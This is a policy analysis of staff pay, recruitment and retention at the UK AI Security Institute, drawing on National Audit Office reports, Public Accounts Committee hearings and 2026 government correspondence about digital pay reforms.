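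It is tempting to conclude that the Institute grew because it paid more. There are several reasons to be careful:

- i.AI did not lack applicants. Nearly 250 people reportedly applied for recently advertised posts, so slow procedures or high standards may have held it back more than pay did. DSIT rejected the claims of hiring problems and said that finding the best people takes time.
- The Institute had class approvals as well as higher pay. If i.AI had to run ordinary competitions, the hiring route alone could explain much of the difference.
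- The two teams recruit different people. An engineer who builds tools to summarise consultation responses may have little interest in testing models for biological risks, and the reverse is also true.
- An average salary across a whole team is a poor guide to what it offered the engineers it failed to hire.

The comparison shows that a well-funded AI team in the same department could still struggle to spend its staff budget, but it cannot separate the effect of pay from the effect of faster hiring.

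### Keeping people

Staff at the Institute have described their time there as a government "tour of duty", according to The New York Times. Many had walked away from multimillion-dollar packages, and the newspaper called recruitment a challenge. Short stays are partly by design, since a 24-month appointment has a fixed end date. If all of the roughly 100 technical staff left after 24 months, the Institute would need to hire about 50 people a year to stay the same size. The terms of the first appointees on the Commission's 2025 list will end around April 2027, unless DSIT extends them or the appointees win permanent posts.

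Most of the recorded turnover is in the Institute's leadership. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, rose to director general within DSIT, then became head of the new AI Taskforce at the centre of government in August 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, replaced him as interim director. By the end of November 2026, the directors were de Zoete and Burnikell, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

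The Institute also lost much of its early research leadership in 2026. According to the Cabinet Office, Leung gave up her full-time roles at the end of September because of personal circumstances. She became the Institute's Vice-Chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that the Institute was his favourite job to date but that he was leaving for family reasons. He planned to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start an alignment research non-profit.

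None of these people publicly blamed pay, and none left to join an AI company. Matt Clifford, who helped build the Taskforce but was not one of its researchers, now works for Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Evidence about engineers and scientists at Levels 4 to 7 would be more useful, because they are under the £145,000 ceiling and companies can most easily tempt them away. The Institute has published no turnover rate for them.

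The Institute's job adverts suggest that managers were worried about pay and retention. In 2026 it advertised salaries of up to £162,500 for the Director and up to £230,000 for the Chief Research Officer, about 40 per cent more for scientific expertise, although the two are equal co-leaders. The Director was expected to stay for at least three years, but this was not a contractual commitment.

Three years after Hogarth started recruiting people by appealing to the mission, the AI Security Institute was still working out how much money it needed to offer as well. It expected its pay and reward lead to develop "non-standard reward approaches" and gather market data on pay, and would judge the person partly on whether decisions about senior pay and the technical allowance became clearer and faster.

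## What auditors and parliamentary committees said

The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, does not appear to have published any study of what the Taskforce or the Institute pays its staff. The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who follow up the NAO's work, does not appear to have held an inquiry into it either. Both have commented at length on government pay for technology staff in general. Their findings help explain why the Institute wanted an allowance, but they mostly concern digital and data specialists in ordinary departments and are not a verdict on the Institute.

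### Comment on the Institute itself

The NAO audits DSIT's accounts, which include the Institute's salaries, every year. It checks whether the accounts are right and whether the department spent its money as Parliament intended. The NAO examines value for money in separate reports on subjects it chooses.

The National Audit Office's (NAO's) 2024 and 2025 overviews of DSIT barely mention the Institute and do not discuss its pay. The 2024 overview only shows the Institute on a chart of the department's structure. *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025) adds only brief references to the Institute's guaranteed access to computing power and to Leung's appointment as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The studies the NAO planned to publish in the first half of 2026 were about research infrastructure, regulators' contribution to growth, and severe space weather.

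The Institute's small budget probably explains much of this. It was initially set at £66 million for 2025–26, less than half a per cent of the £14.2 billion that DSIT and its bodies spent the year before, and technical pay is only part of the £66 million. DSIT did list a lack of the right skills among its 12 main risks. The National Audit Office gives one example of the department's response, which was to look for skills gaps during business planning.

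In its May 2024 report on the governance of AI, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee praised the team the Institute had built and asked the next government to keep empowering it to recruit. This support is useful to the Institute because it came from MPs who followed the subject closely. It does not show whether the government paid the right amount, since an employer that overpays can also assemble a strong team. The request to keep "empowering" recruitment could refer to faster hiring as much as to higher pay.

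### The NAO on AI skills in departments

The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (March 2024) considers how well the Cabinet Office and DSIT were helping public bodies to adopt AI. The Institute's testing of frontier models is outside the report's scope.

In autumn 2023 the auditors sent an online survey to 89 government bodies: 17 ministerial departments, 20 non-ministerial departments and 52 arm's-length bodies, which are public organisations that ministers do not run directly. All but two replied. The 52 arm's-length bodies accounted for about 98 per cent of all arm's-length bodies' operating expenditure, so the survey is a good guide to large organisations but not to small ones. Each body chose who answered for it, and the auditors did not verify the answers.

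The survey listed 13 possible barriers to using AI. Difficulty recruiting or retaining staff with AI skills came joint top with lack of funding:

| Barrier | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting or retaining staff with AI skills | 70% | 7% |
| Lack of funding | 70% | 15% |
| Unclear legal liability | 67% | 10% |
| Lack of good data | 62% | 21% |

The 70 per cent figure, about 61 bodies, shows that the problem was widespread, but not that pay caused it. The question combined recruitment with retention and did not cover the reasons for any difficulty. A department might have agreed because it paid too little, hired too slowly or offered work that did not interest good candidates. Departments that want to adopt AI also need people who can buy, adapt and run systems, and few need someone who can investigate whether a new model might help to build a weapon.

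The National Audit Office's finding on pay relied on its 2023 study of digital transformation, which concluded that public sector pay did not attract the talent needed for the scale of change the government wanted. Digital, data and technology vacancies had risen from 3,900 in April 2022 to 4,100 that October, and the auditors suggested that the government might have to reconsider what it could realistically achieve if the shortage persisted. By autumn 2023, roughly a third of the civil service's digital and data professionals were contractors, agency workers or temporary staff. Even so, the National Audit Office's 2024 recommendations did not include raising pay.

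The auditors' closest comment on the Institute's pay arrangements was a sentence about i.AI, a team that was using pay exceptions "on a case-by-case basis" to offer more than digital specialists in government usually earn. The auditors did not object, though they thought the wider skills shortage would remain hard to solve. By then, the Institute was advertising larger allowances as a standard pay scale.

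### The Public Accounts Committee's inquiry

The Public Accounts Committee examined the NAO's report at a hearing on 30 January 2025. Witnesses included Sarah Munby, DSIT's Permanent Secretary, and Cat Little, her counterpart at the Cabinet Office. Munby had led DSIT since its creation in February 2023, so as Accounting Officer she was answerable for the Taskforce's spending, including pay.

The committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, asked how the government could fill some 4,000 digital vacancies when it paid so much less than companies. He cited DSIT's review of digital government, published that month, which had found a pay gap of 35 per cent, or £30,000 a year, for technical architects, who design how an organisation's computer systems fit together.

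In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Little had already said that digital pay "is not going to be fully competitive". She said the government had tried to set a pay framework that did enough while still giving value for money. She told Clifton-Brown that pay was not the main attraction of the public sector, and that many outsiders wanted to come for a limited period, which she thought was fine. She also wanted the government to talk more about its "incredibly generous" pension. The pension argument is weaker for the Institute's researchers, because the government pays pension contributions on only about half of their package.

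Munby agreed that money was not everything and put more weight on impact. In her view, recruitment worked where teams felt respected and could see their work being used, and failed where experienced specialists felt that policy officials ignored them. She still listed pay among the things the government should be "brilliant" at. DSIT had also made secondments a priority and brought in more than 100 people that way in its first year.

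Her account is close to Hogarth's argument that the Taskforce could compete on mission. Yet her own department, DSIT, was then paying the Institute's researchers large allowances, so it evidently thought that impact alone would not attract enough of them. Neither the MPs nor the witnesses mentioned the Institute in this exchange, which was a missed opportunity because DSIT was already testing in practice what happens when the government closes much of a pay gap.

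The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government*, published on 26 March 2025, does not discuss the Institute either. The MPs noted that about half the roles advertised in the civil service's digital and data campaigns in 2024 went unfilled. They were "sceptical" that DSIT's planned reforms would solve a problem that earlier attempts had not solved. In written evidence, some contributors called for higher pay for specialists, but the committee did not recommend it. It asked DSIT and the Cabinet Office to explain how and by when their reforms would close the skills gap, and how they would monitor progress and report it publicly.

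The figures for technical architects are a useful comparison for the Institute's pay. If the 35 per cent is a share of private sector pay, a gap of £30,000 implies that companies paid about £86,000 and the government about £56,000. The government figure is almost exactly the Institute's 2024–25 base salary for Level 5, £55,805. An allowance of £30,000 would therefore have brought a Level 5 recruit up to the market rate for a technical architect, but the Institute paid £49,195 to £59,195. The extra makes sense only if companies pay frontier AI researchers considerably more than technical architects. They very probably do, but the committee's evidence cannot show how much more.

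### The government's reply and the letters of 2026

The government accepted the recommendation on skills in June 2025, in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), and aimed to carry it out by March 2026. It promised to refine the digital and data pay framework and encourage staff exchanges with companies. It also said it would track the results through workforce data, regular reports from a Workforce Commission and a benchmarking tool for the senior civil service. In its reply, the government did not state how much it would raise pay or how much of the private sector gap it intended to close.

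Clifton-Brown was still asking about progress when the deadline arrived. He noted in a letter to Little dated 5 March (House of Commons, *AI efficiencies*, 2026) that 5.5 per cent of civil servants had digital expertise in April 2025, and asked how the government would reach its goal of 10 per cent.

Emran Mian, who had succeeded Munby at DSIT, answered the committee's recommendation on 11 May. The Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) records that 36 organisations had adopted the pay framework. Mian estimated that departments could together save £105.5 million a year if they adopted it and replaced temporary staff with permanent ones. However, DSIT did not control other departments' hiring or pay, which were also subject to government-wide limits on headcount and spending. Mian warned that a department might be unable to recruit permanent digital staff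 even if it needed them and had the money.

After another letter from Clifton-Brown in June, Mian (2026) set out a timetable on 14 July. The government would publish a digital workforce strategy by the third quarter of 2026–27 and carry out pay reforms by the fourth, which ends in March 2027. It would judge progress partly by recruitment and retention rates, use of the pay framework and reliance on temporary staff. Mian acknowledged that the government had no clear forecast of how many people with AI skills it would need. DSIT has now been broken up, so other parts of government will have to deliver these reforms.

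The reforms will not automatically change what the Institute pays, because its research roles are outside the framework. But if the framework becomes more generous, the pay gap between software engineers at the Institute and those elsewhere in government will shrink.

### Questions for the Institute

The standards that auditors and MPs apply to other spending raise several questions about the Institute's pay, but no auditor or committee is known to have asked the Institute any of them directly.

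One question is whether the pay is fair to colleagues. A technical architect on about £56,000 might have worked in the same department as a Level 5 researcher with the same base salary but about twice the total pay. The government's answer, given in the Institute's job adverts, is that the work requires expertise in frontier AI. This is a reason to pay researchers differently, but it does not explain the size of the difference. Other staff may also find the allowances harder to accept during cuts. According to the National Audit Office, DSIT planned to save £32 million a year by 2028–29, partly by reducing headcount and changing the mix of grades.

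MPs could also ask to see the benchmarking. For technical architects, DSIT published the percentage gap and the sum of money, which anyone can compare with a government salary. It has published nothing similar for AI safety researchers, although Hogarth has said the Institute benchmarks its salaries against industry's. The Treasury's rule on private sector comparisons did not cover the Institute's standard packages, which were below the senior pay threshold. A median for each level would reveal little about any individual, though there is a case for keeping some of the data private because candidates and rival employers could use it in negotiations.

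The hardest question is whether the higher pay worked. Mian promised the committee recruitment and retention rates for digital staff, and the same figures for the Institute would be a good start. The Institute publishes its headcount, but that is not enough to show whether higher pay helped. The Civil Service Commission checks hiring exceptions but does not assess whether the pay was necessary.

The National Audit Office is fairly sympathetic to experiments of this kind in its general advice on innovation. It wants public bodies to be clear about how much risk they will accept, learn quickly, stop what fails and expand what succeeds. By that standard, roughly doubling researchers' salaries was reasonable to try in 2023, when DSIT had one frontier AI researcher and a summit to prepare for. After three years, the government should be able to show what it learned.

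The government should also be able to show what the alternatives would have cost. Mian's estimate of £105.5 million in savings is based on the idea that a better-paid permanent employee can be cheaper than a contractor. This is the best financial argument for higher pay in the committee's correspondence, but it applies to the Institute only if contractors were the realistic alternative. The government might instead have borrowed more researchers from universities, paid outside laboratories to run some of the tests, or hired fewer people. It has not published a comparison of the cost of these options with that of the allowance.
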